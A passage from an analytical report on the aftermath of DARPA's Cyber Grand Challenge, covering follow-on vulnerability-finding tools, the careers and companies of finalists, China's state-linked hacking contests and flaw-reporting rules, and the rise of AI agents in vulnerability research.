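Tools that worked on the contest programs did not always work on real software. When QSYM's developers tried Driller on 11 widely used open-source programs and libraries, it could not handle five of them because it did not model enough of a real operating system. The contest programs had helped QSYM's developers measure their own tool, but they still had to solve problems that DECREE had been designed to avoid. QSYM found 13 previously unknown bugs in eight of the 11, even though others had already fuzzed them for a long time. This research helped defenders, since bugs in such software can affect many users.

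### CHESS brings people back

DARPA's next program in this area, Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS), dropped the rule against human help. It aimed to find and fix flaws faster by adding human knowledge to cyber reasoning systems, according to Ziegler, Huiras and Ong (2023) in *Edge of the Art in Vulnerability Research Version 5*. The three writers belonged to a team of expert hackers whose performance served as the baseline. The team had to keep up with the field to be a fair baseline, so it published a survey of new tools every six months.

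Yan Shoshitaishvili, one of angr's creators, worked on a CHESS system at Arizona State University and described its problems in slides from 2020 or later (Shoshitaishvili, in *A Look at Resilience Breakdowns of Human-assisted Cyber Reasoning Systems*). Most were mundane. Some test programs came with the wrong network port in their description, and others lacked permission to run. A person could have corrected either mistake easily, but the system could not report the problem to its users or let them fix it. Another program created so many tiny files that the file system could hold no more. The team ran into these faults before it could study the harder question of how people and machines should divide the work.

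The same slides give a new explanation for Mayhem's breakdown in the 2016 final. A bug had made Mechanical Phish submit thousands of identical patches. Mayhem, which analyzed its rivals' patches, could not handle that many and went offline. Both programs suffered from fragile engineering, which better algorithms for finding flaws would not have fixed.

Four years or more after the final, Shoshitaishvili wrote that no existing technique allowed "safe, automated, targeted program repair", so each flaw a machine found made more work for the people who had to fix it. Shoshitaishvili noted that AMP, a DARPA program separate from CHESS, was working on patches for compiled software. There would have been less need for AMP if the contest had largely solved repair.

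### Finding, exploiting or patching?

Finding flaws attracted the most research. Bui and colleagues left out papers that mainly proposed new fuzzers, partly because other reviews covered them and partly because that literature was so large that it had overshadowed other approaches, so their review can't be used to compare the amount of research on finding flaws with the amount on exploiting them. But all the later tools described above that used the contest's programs as a benchmark were for finding flaws, although the programs also came with everything needed to test patches.

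The 67 studies on exploits appeared in 71 papers, 13 from 2005 to 2013 and 58 from 2014 to 2024. The yearly average rose from about 1.4 to 5.3. The increase began soon after DARPA announced the contest, which makes some influence plausible, but much of the growth was in areas the contest had not touched. Only 28 of the 67 studies dealt with memory flaws, the kind that DARPA's programs contained. Another 24 targeted web software, where the typical attack inserts commands into a database query or a web page.

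Most of these studies also did not produce a complete exploit. Of the 67 studies, 51 generated exploits and 16 generated security tests, which developers can rerun to check that a flaw has not come back. But 35 of the 51 produced only part of an exploit, such as the malicious input without the program that delivers it. Bui and colleagues count harmless demonstrations as exploits, so the numbers do not measure how much of the work was meant for attackers.

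Relatively little of this research became a usable public tool. In September 2026, Bui and colleagues found working links to the code for 31 of the 67 studies. They judged that 14 of these tools could run unattended in a software maker's routine testing with little extra work. Defenders would need to put more effort into using the others, and attackers would face many of the same obstacles.

The effect on repair is harder to measure because the review does not cover it. Researchers were working on automatic repair well before the contest. GenProg, which searches for a fix by making and testing many small changes to source code, dates from 2009. The contest instead required systems to repair compiled code within minutes, with no human check. Since general protections were often easier to add, teams had little reason to pursue the kind of repair that Shoshitaishvili still found missing in CHESS.

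### What would have happened without the contest

Automatic exploit writing existed before the contest, and Carnegie Mellon researchers published the first version of Mayhem in 2012. In ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, an employee recalled that the company then spent thousands of hours over two years extending Mayhem for the contest, focusing mainly on symbolic execution. The contest made an existing system stronger and gave its developers a reason to make it patch programs as well as attack them.

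Driller was not the first tool to combine fuzzing with symbolic execution either. Stephens and colleagues discussed several earlier approaches, including Hybrid Fuzz Testing, which first used symbolic execution to find points inside a program and then fuzzed from there. Driller's advance was to use symbolic execution, the slower method, only when fuzzing got stuck. Someone else might well have come up with this, but the contest gave Shellphish a reason to try it in 2015 and more than 100 unfamiliar programs to test it on.

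Manès and colleagues, in the survey discussed earlier, attributed fuzzing's popularity partly to its use by attackers and contest teams. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who had reached the final, attributed it to AFL's success at finding vulnerabilities. The second explanation fits the dates better, because AFL was already well known before the final. The contest may still have drawn the interest of some people who had not been paying attention to fuzzing.

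Google's OSS-Fuzz is the most important case for defenders. It continuously fuzzes open-source software on Google's computers and reports bugs privately to the software's maintainers. It would almost certainly exist without DARPA's contest, although Google launched it in December 2016, four months after the final. Google has described it as a response to Heartbleed, a flaw made public in 2014 that exposed secret data on a large share of the web's secure servers and that fuzzing could have caught. Google had also been fuzzing its Chrome browser on a large scale for years.

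The case that the contest changed research is stronger for work that was expensive and brought researchers little academic credit, such as building the collection of test programs. Several teams had to write original software, hide flaws in it, prove that each flaw worked and supply thousands of tests. Before DARPA's collection, the available test sets were mostly short pieces of flawed code, and no university group had an obvious reason to pay for something so much larger.

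Complete systems are another example. *Mechanical Phish* (2018), an article by the system's builders, Shellphish, credits the contest with a "key role" in turning disconnected research ideas into autonomous systems. They had an interest in saying so, since they had won $1.5 million from it. But the claim is believable, because joining the parts took months of engineering that Shellphish said it had to put ahead of research. CHESS also plausibly depended on the contest, since it set out to improve the kind of system the contest had produced.

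### What language models have changed

These results all concern older techniques. The review by Bui and colleagues covers work through 2024 and includes only five studies that used machine learning to generate exploits or tests. Three of the five judged the output by comparing it with a reference answer instead of running it. Language-model agents can now read a program's code, work out what input it requires, and write and test an exploit or a patch. They can often tell from the code that a program requires the number 809110, whereas Driller needed a solver to find it. Fuzzers are still useful alongside these agents because a crash confirms that a suspected flaw is real.

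## Where did the competitors and their companies go?

The code that Shellphish released in 2016 was hard to reuse, but the people who built the contest machines could take what they had learned to their next jobs. Most of the jobs on public record are in defense or university research. Kudu Dynamics took the clearest path into offensive work, but it ran the Cyber Grand Challenge's final and did not compete in it.

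The public record probably overstates the share of defensive work. Companies that sell testing tools gain from announcing that they employ a finalist, while intelligence agencies and exploit brokers, which buy and resell exploits, seldom say whom they hire. No systematic study of the finalists' careers seems to exist, so the evidence consists of individual cases, many of them reported by companies with something to sell.

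### Mayhem goes to the Pentagon

Carnegie Mellon researchers, including David Brumley and Thanassis Avgerinos, founded ForAllSecure in 2012, the year before DARPA announced its contest. After its Mayhem system won in 2016, the company had to decide what to sell. *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon*, a 2020 Wired article by Simonite, reports that Brumley, the chief executive, set aside Mayhem's attack functions because he thought defense was more important.

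Simonite reported that the governments of China and Israel also offered contracts for Mayhem. In an earlier CyberScoop article, *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used* (2017), Brumley said he had turned down a handful of foreign military organizations that had approached the company. The offers are good evidence that the contest attracted governments' attention, but neither reporter explained what the foreign buyers wanted Mayhem for. It could have been attack, defense or both.

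ForAllSecure instead signed a two-year, seven-figure contract with the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office that buys technology from start-ups. The contract was part of Project Voltron, in which several companies were to look for flaws in military software, including software on Navy ships and aircraft. CyberScoop noted that the military could use Mayhem for offensive hacking, but the contract listed only defensive uses, such as custom patching and continuous penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses).

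The contest probably helped ForAllSecure get this contract. Brumley thought the 2016 final was the first time the Defense Department had seen autonomy in cybersecurity, and said the response since then had been "incredible". He was describing his own customer, but the Pentagon bought the technology a little over a year after the final, which supports his account.

In one trial, the military asked ForAllSecure to examine the control software of a commercial passenger plane that also has a US military version. Mayhem found a vulnerability within minutes, and the plane's manufacturer confirmed and fixed it. This is much better evidence of a benefit to defenders than any score in the final, because the software was real and the manufacturer accepted the finding.

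In April 2020 the Pentagon office, by then called the Defense Innovation Unit, awarded ForAllSecure a five-year contract. Press reports often gave its value as $45 million, but ForAllSecure (2020) said it was worth "up to" that amount, so the military may have spent much less. Eversden, of the defense news site C4ISRNET, named four users: the Air Force's 96th Cyberspace Test Group and 90th Cyberspace Operations Squadron, the Naval Sea Systems Command, and an Army research center for communications and intelligence systems. Intelligence agencies could also buy Mayhem under the contract.

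Some of these customers might have had offensive uses for Mayhem. It could find flaws in commercial software without the developer's help, so an agency could have run it on a foreign government's programs as well as its own. No public report shows that any agency did, but Mayhem's results could be classified, so outsiders would probably not have learned of it. Eversden described the work as testing US weapons systems. The military had good reason to want that, because nearly all the weapons systems the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017 had serious vulnerabilities, according to a 2018 government report.

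Civilian customers used Mayhem on their own products. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies' websites, tried it on software that resizes images. Mayhem altered sample photos until one crashed the program and exposed a bug, and Cloudflare then made the tool a standard part of its security work. Mayhem also found a flaw in OpenWRT, software that runs on millions of networking devices. Two ForAllSecure interns used it to find a flaw in software that sends video from a phone to a television, which earned them a reward from Netflix.

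Free fuzzers already existed, so these customers might have found some of the same bugs without Mayhem. David Haynes, a security engineer at Cloudflare, told Simonite that most companies did not fuzz routinely because the tools needed too much adapting for each program. Mayhem's main advantage for Cloudflare was that it needed less adapting.

### Why the product stopped patching

Brumley announced the 2020 contract in ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense*. He divided the contest machine into discovery, patching and strategy, and the product kept only discovery. Strategy meant deciding how to respond to attackers while keeping a system useful.

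One reason was that Brumley expected each of the three parts to take years to turn into something customers could use. The early military users also wanted the company to concentrate on finding flaws. Turning even that part into a product took ten versions of Mayhem. Brumley told Eversden that contest software only has to work for its developers, while a product has to be installed repeatedly at sites they have never seen. In 2017 the company expected Mayhem to run on Windows soon, but in 2020 it still handled only Linux programs.

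Lawyers also suggested that a customer who let Mayhem patch another company's software might break the license agreement or lose the right to support. ForAllSecure maintained that the technology was ready, because Mayhem could already measure whether a patch slowed a program by 2% or 5%. That seems too optimistic. Measuring how much a patch slows a program is easier than making sure it fixes the right bug, which Shoshitaishvili still considered an unsolved problem around that time.

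Dropping repair was a considerable change of plan, since Brumley had said in 2017 that the Defense Department was interested in Mayhem largely for its "self-healing" abilities. The Defense Innovation Unit's product page, *Automated Vulnerability Detection & Remediation (VOLTRON)*, still has "remediation" in its title but describes a tool that finds flaws and generates tests. Strategy was easier to give up, because a company that tests its own program before release has no rival machine to outguess and loses no points for a round of downtime.

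### From testing software to training models

ForAllSecure later renamed itself Mayhem Security. It had raised at least $36 million from investors when Bugcrowd bought it in November 2025, according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*. Bugcrowd arranges for outside hackers to test its customers' systems. All 11 Mayhem Security employees joined Bugcrowd.

The two companies did not disclose the price. SecurityWeek's *Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem* reports Bugcrowd's claim that the purchase nearly doubled its valuation, previously reported at more than $1 billion. That would be a remarkable increase from buying Mayhem, which had 11 employees.

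Bugcrowd (2025) called its new acquisition "a pioneer in AI offensive security". In this industry, "offensive" often means attacking a customer's systems with permission, so the label alone is not evidence that the company had begun to help intruders. But the company had changed its business in another way and was already supplying reinforcement learning environments. These are prepared tasks that a language model attempts repeatedly. A program scores the results, and the model's developer uses the scores to improve the model.

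In May 2026 Bugcrowd launched a larger version of this service, built on Mayhem's technology. Bugcrowd (2026) advertised hundreds of thousands of environments, made from flaws in real open-source software, in which models could learn to find, exploit and fix vulnerabilities. Bugcrowd's job advertisement *Reinforcement Learning Infrastructure (Cybersecurity)* named Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere as users. In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026) said that the company supplied some partners with up to 10,000 environments a month, using a method that came out of a decade of DARPA work.

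Brumley's decision in 2016 kept attack functions out of one product, but ten years after the final, the company's successor was selling exploitation again, this time as a skill for AI models to learn. Although the customers are AI developers and a defender can use an exploit to check a patch, Bugcrowd has little control over what people later do with a model that has learned to write exploits.

### Veterans of the first contest in the second

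Several members of Shellphish stayed in universities. Ruoyu Wang and Shoshitaishvili both went to Arizona State University (ASU), where Wang became a professor and worked on DARPA's CHESS program.

Shellphish also reached the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, with a new generation of students. One ASU doctoral student, Wil Gibbs, turned research from the contest into a start-up with $1.5 million in funding, according to ASU's *From hackademic to funded founder*. Gibbs wants to help companies whose scanners produce more warnings than anyone can handle, and estimates that only about 50 of 1,000 warnings are important to fix.

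Other veterans of the 2016 contest returned. Tyler Nighswander, who had been on ForAllSecure's winning team, spoke for Theori, the security company that came third in 2025. Brumley says he designed the second contest's scoring. These cases suggest that the Cyber Grand Challenge helped keep a group of specialists working on the same problem, though many of them had known each other from capture-the-flag contests before DARPA offered any prizes.

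Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, took its methods to Microsoft. According to Microsoft Research, Walker worked on a free fuzzing platform that developers could run themselves, built with many of the company's main product teams. Walker was still a research manager at Microsoft in November 2026.

Much less is public about what became of Xandra, the runner-up in 2016. GrammaTech's team, TECHx, built it in Ithaca, New York, and Charlottesville, Virginia. GrammaTech's account of the contest describes the machine in detail but contains little about whether the contest changed anyone's career.

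### Microsoft, Theori and Trail of Bits

In the best-documented group move, Georgia Tech professor Taesoo Kim and several other members of Team Atlanta joined Microsoft after the team won the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. The team included many of Kim's current and former doctoral students. In *From research to reality*, a 2026 Microsoft interview, Kim recalled that after the victory they discussed which company to join. Those who chose Microsoft did so partly because it owns both Windows and GitHub, where a large share of the world's programmers store their code.

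In about six months they built MDASH, a system of language-model agents that finds flaws and proposes fixes. Microsoft's developers use it to scan their own code, often before a release. This helps defenders directly, because the developers who receive the findings can change the software. Kim said the contest had influenced everything the group did at Microsoft. The company might well have built a similar system anyway, but without a team that had just spent two years on the problem.

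Kim's laboratory at Microsoft is called Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation (FORGE), and one of its next aims is to write exploits automatically. Kim explains that a working exploit shows how serious a flaw is and provides an objective test of whether a patch stops it. Kim (2026) reports in *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* that the laboratory had extended its search for flaws from Windows to the Linux kernel by October 2026.

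Theori offers its system, Xint, to businesses and also uses it to look for flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, decided not to sell its system, Buttercup, because doing so would "fundamentally" change the company, its research director told Cybersecurity Dive in 2026. The $5 million it won from DARPA strengthened an already established security firm and the existing career of its founder, Dan Guido. He had learned the trade in a student hacking laboratory and later helped run a large student capture-the-flag contest, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*.

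These tools have been slow to reach the defenders who most need them. By 2026 Theori had agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Nighswander said some operators thought their own security staff were sufficient, while others were interested but could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success working with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices, and says many of the flaws have been fixed. But it had to build an entirely new system for the devices, whose software usually comes without source code.

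### Signs of offensive work

No public record seems to show a finalist from either contest joining an exploit broker or an intelligence agency. People rarely announce such moves, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that no finalist made one.

It is hard to infer a person's work from their employer, as with Raytheon, the defense contractor behind the fourth-placed machine, Rubeus. Before the 2016 final, Raytheon (2016) said its team was developing ways to diagnose and mitigate vulnerabilities automatically. The company also had a division called Cyber Offense & Defense Experts, and a recruitment page, Raytheon Technologies' *Looking for a Challenge?*, listed vulnerability research and the development of tools for breaking into networks among its specialties. Members of the contest team could have moved into that division without changing employers, but there is no public evidence that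 they did.

Kudu Dynamics is a much clearer case. Its first task was running the Cyber Grand Challenge event, according to *Cybersecurity at Kudu Dynamics* (Revelle, 2023), a talk a Kudu employee gave at Montana State University. By the time of the talk, the company had more than 130 employees, and its work included finding flaws in hardware and software and writing exploits for them. The defense contractor Leidos bought Kudu for $300 million in May 2025 (Washington Technology, *Leidos bets on offensive cyber with $300M Kudu acquisition*, 2025). Leidos (2025) said the purchase would speed up its strategy for "AI-enabled offensive cyber". Three months later, DEF CON's program listed Kudu employees as the leaders of challenge design and scoring research for the AI Cyber Challenge.

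DARPA's defensive contests thus gave work to Kudu, which Leidos later bought for its offensive skills. The first contest probably helped Kudu recruit and gain a reputation with the military. But nearly nine years passed between the 2016 final and the sale, and Kudu did much other defense work in that time. No public source traces any of its exploits to contest code. It is also unclear whether the contest helped start the company, because Revelle dates its founding to 2015 and Leidos to 2013.

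## What did China take from the Cyber Grand Challenge, and who receives the flaws found in its contests?

DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge once, but Chinese organizers copied it and had held at least seven similar contests by 2021, the later ones under military supervision. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to a machine that competed in these contests. The best-documented link between a Chinese contest and an attack involves the Tianfu Cup, where people break into real products under rules that give the state an early claim on the flaws they find.

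### The Robot Hacking Games

Cary found that Chinese policy publications and trade magazines were promoting the importance of DARPA's contest soon after its announcement. In 2014 President Xi Jinping signaled that China should become a "cyber powerhouse", a deliberately vague goal that officials then had to turn into a list of technologies. Xu Guibao, the think-tank official whom Mayhem had impressed, proposed one such technology in a 2017 article about US automation, urging China to speed up work on robots for repair, attack and defense, by which he meant cyber reasoning systems. Cary thinks a national AI plan from about the same time adopted this advice, but the plan only called for more research on AI in cybersecurity, which many other people could have suggested.

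The Cyber Grand Challenge more clearly inspired the first Robot Hacking Game, held in Wuhan in late 2017. Its organizers tried to recreate the 2016 final, and the teams decorated their server racks with the same lights and colored trim. The scoring was different, but the machines again had to find, exploit and patch flaws. The 22 teams included one each from the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The National University of Defense Technology, an academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), won. Cary writes that it beat a finalist from DARPA's contest, but the identification is uncertain because the American team competed under a new name and Cary linked it to the earlier contest through one researcher's CV.

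The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, supervised the first game through its 13th Bureau, together with the Ministry of Education and the national cyberspace regulator. The bureau helps protect government systems, but some of its regional offices also run hacking operations, so its involvement does not show whether it was interested in defense or attack. The military's interest is clearer. In 2019 the PLA Information Engineering University, part of the branch responsible for military hacking, helped oversee a robot contest for college students. In 2021 a laboratory that Cary traced to the PLA's weapons-development department ran another contest, which added a game for teams of two people and an automated system, similar to the cooperation DARPA was studying in CHESS.

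Winners received about $50,000, compared with $250,000 in private contests. Cary suggests that strong teams still entered because party committees in universities and companies could encourage them to, and because an organization that was able to do this research but declined would have looked out of step with the party.

Cary could not establish how well any of this worked. The study does not count the flaws the machines found or the patches they wrote, so nobody can compare them with the 2016 machines. Cary knew of no tool that found, exploited and patched flaws in ordinary software. The 13th Bureau stopped hosting the games after late 2018, and Cary could only suggest that it might have moved the research in-house. Cary expects state hackers to adopt the technology, but bases this partly on what happened after the Tianfu Cup, a contest for human hackers.

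As of 2021, the company Integrity Tech owned the Robot Hacking Game format and had hosted every game. In September 2024, the FBI announced that it had seized control of a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) run by Integrity Tech. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024) recounts that US agencies accused the company of compromising hundreds of thousands of internet-connected devices. As with Kudu Dynamics in the United States, the clearest tie to offensive work is through the company that staged the contest, not the contestants. Cary and Benincasa think running practice networks for contests probably made Integrity Tech better at real operations, but they cannot tell by how much. No public evidence connects the botnet to a contest machine.

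### Why Chinese teams left Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own has paid people to break into up-to-date commercial products since 2007, and the flaws they find go to the product makers. Chinese teams came to dominate the contest. Benincasa (2024), in *From Vegas to Chengdu*, a study for the university ETH Zürich, calculated that they won 13% of the prize money in 2014, 42% in 2015, 68% in 2016 and 79% in 2017. In 2017 they took $665,000 of $833,000, and a team from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 came first.

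Later in 2017 Qihoo 360's own founder, Zhou Hongyi, dismissed such victories as "imaginary". He argued that the hackers and their knowledge should stay in China because flaws had strategic value. The following year the government barred Chinese teams from such contests abroad. The cyberspace regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, also issued a notice on hacking contests. It repeated that hackers needed to apply to the police ministry before traveling to compete, and it told organizers not to attract entrants with high-value prizes. Its rule on reporting flaws to the government named "public security and other relevant departments" as the recipients. But the notice also encouraged several ministries to promote hacking contests.

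The Tianfu Cup began in Chengdu in November 2018 as a domestic replacement for Pwn2Own. It offered large prizes despite the ban on them. In 2021, its contestants demonstrated 30 successful exploits against important US software, 40% more than at Pwn2Own that year, according to *From World Champions to State Assets* (Benincasa, 2024).

In 2022 and 2023, nobody at Pwn2Own tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel phone, which ended a 15-year run of attempts on Apple products. Benincasa thinks the absence of the Chinese specialists is a better explanation than the phones having become unbreakable. Apple and Google therefore probably received fewer reports of flaws through the contest.

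### The iPhone exploit and the leaked chats

In 2019 Google reported that a flaw from a prize-winning iPhone exploit at the first Tianfu Cup bore striking similarities to a hacking campaign against Uyghurs, an ethnic minority that the Chinese government persecutes (Insurance Journal). The attackers could have found the flaw independently. But Cary cites a 2021 MIT Technology Review investigation, which concluded that the Chinese government had watched contests for new techniques, quickly acquired them and used them against targets in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. Nothing known about DARPA's contest links a contestant's work as closely to a real attack.

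A leak of internal files in 2024 suggested that this was not an isolated case. The files, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, came from i-Soon, a contractor that hacked foreign governments for Chinese agencies. In one chat, employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, a researcher who studied the logs, told Bloomberg that the Cup was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. As Benincasa describes such a system, security agencies would collect the flaws contestants find and pass them to their provincial branches, which would hand them to contractors like i-Soon.

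The chats are good evidence that contractors expected to get flaws this way, but they don't show how many flaws the contractors received or whether those flaws still worked when they arrived.

### What Chinese law requires

The 2018 notice covered contests. Broader regulations took effect in September 2021, requiring flaws to be reported to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Writers disagree about who must comply. Some press accounts apply the requirement to everything a Chinese researcher finds, while a correction to Benincasa's article limits the deadline to organizations doing business in China. Cary and Benincasa give the narrowest interpretation. They write that a strict reading requires a contestant to tell the product's maker and no one else until a patch is public, but that some researchers report to the ministry anyway out of fear.

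The Log4Shell case helps to explain the fear. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud-computing business found this flaw in a free logging tool used in software around the world, and told the tool's maintainers directly. They released a patch a few weeks later, which is how coordinated disclosure should work. The ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with the business because the company had not told the authorities.

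China's Foreign Ministry told Bloomberg that the regulations are meant to prevent leaks and that they "explicitly support" reporting flaws directly to product makers, including foreign ones. The critics' account can still be true, because a researcher can tell both Microsoft and the government, and the government can use the flaw until Microsoft's customers install a patch.

The intelligence services also receive flaws through a voluntary channel. The Ministry of State Security runs a national database of flaws and ranks the companies that supply it. Only 29 companies are in the top tier, and they have to submit a minimum number of flaws each year to stay there. More than half of them help organize or sponsor the contests that Benincasa studied.

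### A few researchers behind many reports

To find out who was discovering flaws in Western products, Benincasa collected the public records of three bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The records contained 7,870 reports to Microsoft, 3,750 to Google's Android and 6,167 to Apple. Benincasa counted doubtful cases as coming from outside China, so the results may understate China's share. Chinese researchers submitted 27% of the reported flaws between 2017 and 2023. Researchers elsewhere submitted 59%, and the rest had no named source.

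| Program | Chinese reports per month, 2017–2020 | From 2021 | Chinese share, 2017–2020 | From 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 19 | 19 | over 50% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 18 | 22 | over 25% | 18% |
| Apple (data end in January 2022) | 6 | 11 | about 15% | 28% |

Western companies continued to receive reports from Chinese researchers after the reporting law took effect. The number of Chinese reports held steady for Android and rose for the other two, even though Qihoo 360, once the largest contributor, sharply reduced its reports after the US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2020. The records cannot show whether researchers withheld their most valuable finds, or how long the state had known about a flaw before the maker did.

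Much of this work depended on very few people. Yuki Chen accounted for 68% of the flaws that Qihoo 360's Vulcan team reported to Microsoft. When Chen left to help start Cyber Kunlun, Vulcan's reports fell sharply and Cyber Kunlun's rose. Chen submitted 62% of Cyber Kunlun's reports. Zinuo Han's move from Qihoo 360 to the phone maker OPPO had a similar effect on reports to Android. Both Qihoo 360 and Cyber Kunlun are in the top tier of suppliers to the Ministry of State Security's database.

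This concentration is surprising in a country with so many contests. Cary and Benincasa counted 129 hacking contests in China since 2004, 54 of which were annual. The largest, the police ministry's Wangding Cup, drew more than 35,000 or more than 50,000 participants in one year, depending on which of their figures is used. It includes a Robot Hacking Game, so DARPA's format was still in use in 2024.

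Cary and Benincasa warn that their attendance totals are inflated. If ten students enter one year and eight return the next with two newcomers, the total is 20, although only 12 people took part. Where a source gave only the number of teams, they assumed four people per team, and they filled in missing years with averages. The number of contests is more reliable, and it had begun to rise sharply by 2014, two years before DARPA's final. They attribute the growth to Chinese teams' success at DEF CON and Pwn2Own. China was already enthusiastic about hacking contests when DARPA's contest gave it the idea for one type of game.

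Tens of thousands of people enter these contests, while a handful account for a large part of the flaws reported to Western companies. The contests may therefore be more useful to the state for finding rare talent than for mass training. But Benincasa's data come from bug bounties, which include only the flaws people choose to report, so an equally skilled researcher who works in secret would not appear in them.

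### Does it matter most who hears first?

Researchers from the same Chinese companies attacked the same kinds of products at Pwn2Own and the Tianfu Cup, using the same skills. The most important difference was that results from Pwn2Own went to the product's maker, which could start on a patch, while those from the Tianfu Cup went to the state, which could start on an attack. This suggests that the rule about who learns of the flaws first decides whom a contest helps, and that the contest itself is close to neutral.

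The argument is persuasive for contests that uncover new flaws in real products, although it relies heavily on one well-documented exploit. It also depends on early access being what makes Chinese hackers effective, and Benincasa is not sure that it is. Western companies receive many flaw reports from China, yet Chinese state hackers keep breaking into their products. The hackers may be using different flaws from the ones reported, or their victims may be slow to install patches or have poor security in general. If slow patching is the main reason, telling the maker first would help less than the argument implies.

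The rule also has little effect on most Chinese contests. Of the 54 recurring ones, 51 are capture-the-flag games, which normally use prepared programs or known flaws, so there is nothing new to report. These games train people who can work in either attack or defense. In September 2025 a contest in Beijing attracted more than 2,000 teams, and one of the first prizes went to a power company's research institute, which presumably wants to protect the grid. In the same week 118 employers offered 5,161 cybersecurity jobs at a recruitment fair in the city (China Daily). Other contests recruit for the state. Police officials use the Wangding Cup to pick candidates for a national talent program, and semifinalists in a contest co-founded by the 13th Bureau go into a national talent database. Security services can also learn new methods by watching how contestants attack a familiar target, even when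 the flaw is already known.

One contest may itself have been an attack. Before the Zhujian Cup, held at a defense-linked university over New Year's Eve 2023, students had to pass a political background check and promise to delete any data they took and remove any back doors they left on the target. These promises would make no sense on a practice network, which holds no real data. Cary and Benincasa suspect that the students were attacking a real intelligence target, but acknowledge that they lack conclusive proof. If they are right, the contest helped whoever wanted intelligence from that target, regardless of the rules on reporting flaws.

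Western governments also collect flaws and keep them secret. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools allegedly stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Greg Austin, who has advised governments on China's cyber policy, told Bloomberg that the NSA and CIA keep flaws to attack other countries' systems, and that "China's the same". An unpatched phone remains vulnerable whether a government demanded the flaw or bought it.

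Requiring researchers to disclose flaws does affect how many a government gets. Dustin Childs, who helps run Pwn2Own, said that the NSA does not force researchers to disclose what they find. US agencies have to discover flaws themselves or buy them in a market where middlemen add a markup, as Bernsen, Sherman and Patja (2025) discussed in a podcast. Benincasa argues that China gets the work of some of the world's best researchers on a large scale and at no cost. But Pwn2Own's rule only protects users from the flaws that people bring to the contest, and an American or European researcher with a better offer from a government supplier can stay away.

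The difference between the two systems could also narrow. Benincasa describes an open letter in which senior figures from more than 50 organizations objected to a proposed EU rule that would make software publishers report unpatched flaws to an EU agency within 24 hours. They feared that dozens of government agencies could then see the flaws before anyone had fixed them.

### Chinese targets and AI agents

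Chinese contests increasingly target Chinese products. The Tianfu Cup concentrated on Western products but added more domestic targets in 2023, and other events now include Chinese electric cars, phones and computers. Benincasa links this to the government's drive to replace foreign technology, known as "Delete America". In August 2026, 136 teams attacked simulated factory controls and car systems at an industrial contest (Zhu, 2026, *第十届工业信息安全技能大赛工控安全锦标赛收官*).

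This could help Chinese defenders, since the state has good reason to want domestic products patched. But the police also spy on people in China, as the Uyghur case shows, and a secret flaw in a Chinese phone would help them do it.

After a two-year break, the Tianfu Cup returned on January 29 and 30, 2026. The Ministry of Public Security now organizes it, according to the research group Natto Thoughts, cited in Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* reported that total prizes fell to about $140,000, from $1.9 million in 2021, and that no official results became public. The target list still included the iPhone 17, Windows 11 and Google Chrome, so the move to domestic products is far from complete. With the police in charge and almost nothing published, outsiders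 have even less chance than before of tracing a flaw from the contest to a patch or an attack.

Most of what is known about the results comes from the winner, 360 Digital Security Group, part of Qihoo 360. The company says a system of cooperating AI agents contributed to about half of the flaws it identified at the Cup and has found close to 1,000 in all. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* gives reasons for caution. The company claimed one Windows flaw that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Benincasa compared the system to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of a researcher's work. He thought the system did not yet match the reasoning described for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of flaws.

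Contests for fully automated hacking have also returned, now with language models. In 2025 the technology company Tencent held one in which 238 teams built agents to break into systems without human help, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025). In August 2026 a new contest in Hong Kong, co-organized by the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, drew 290 teams, and the 40 finalists used AI agents to look for flaws in a simulated environment (Qianlong's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026)). Like the Robot Hacking Games, these contests train people and improve tools without necessarily exposing flaws in anyone's products.

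The tools can then search real software for flaws, where the reporting rules apply. Benincasa expects those rules to matter more than any technical gap between Chinese and American systems. Until recently, the number of researchers like Yuki Chen in China limited how many flaws the state could collect. If 360's count is roughly right, its agents have already found more flaws than Chen's old team could report to Microsoft in several years.

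## Did the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023–2025 turn automation towards repair?

Like the Tianfu Cup, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) used real software, but the real flaws its machines found went to the software's maintainers. A correct patch earned three times as many points as proof that a flaw existed, and about two-thirds of the points in the final depended on repair. The contest pushed teams to build serious patching systems, but 16% to 21% of the top two teams' patches were wrong. Afterwards, the parts of the systems that found flaws were the first that outsiders could easily reuse.

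### Real programs with planted flaws

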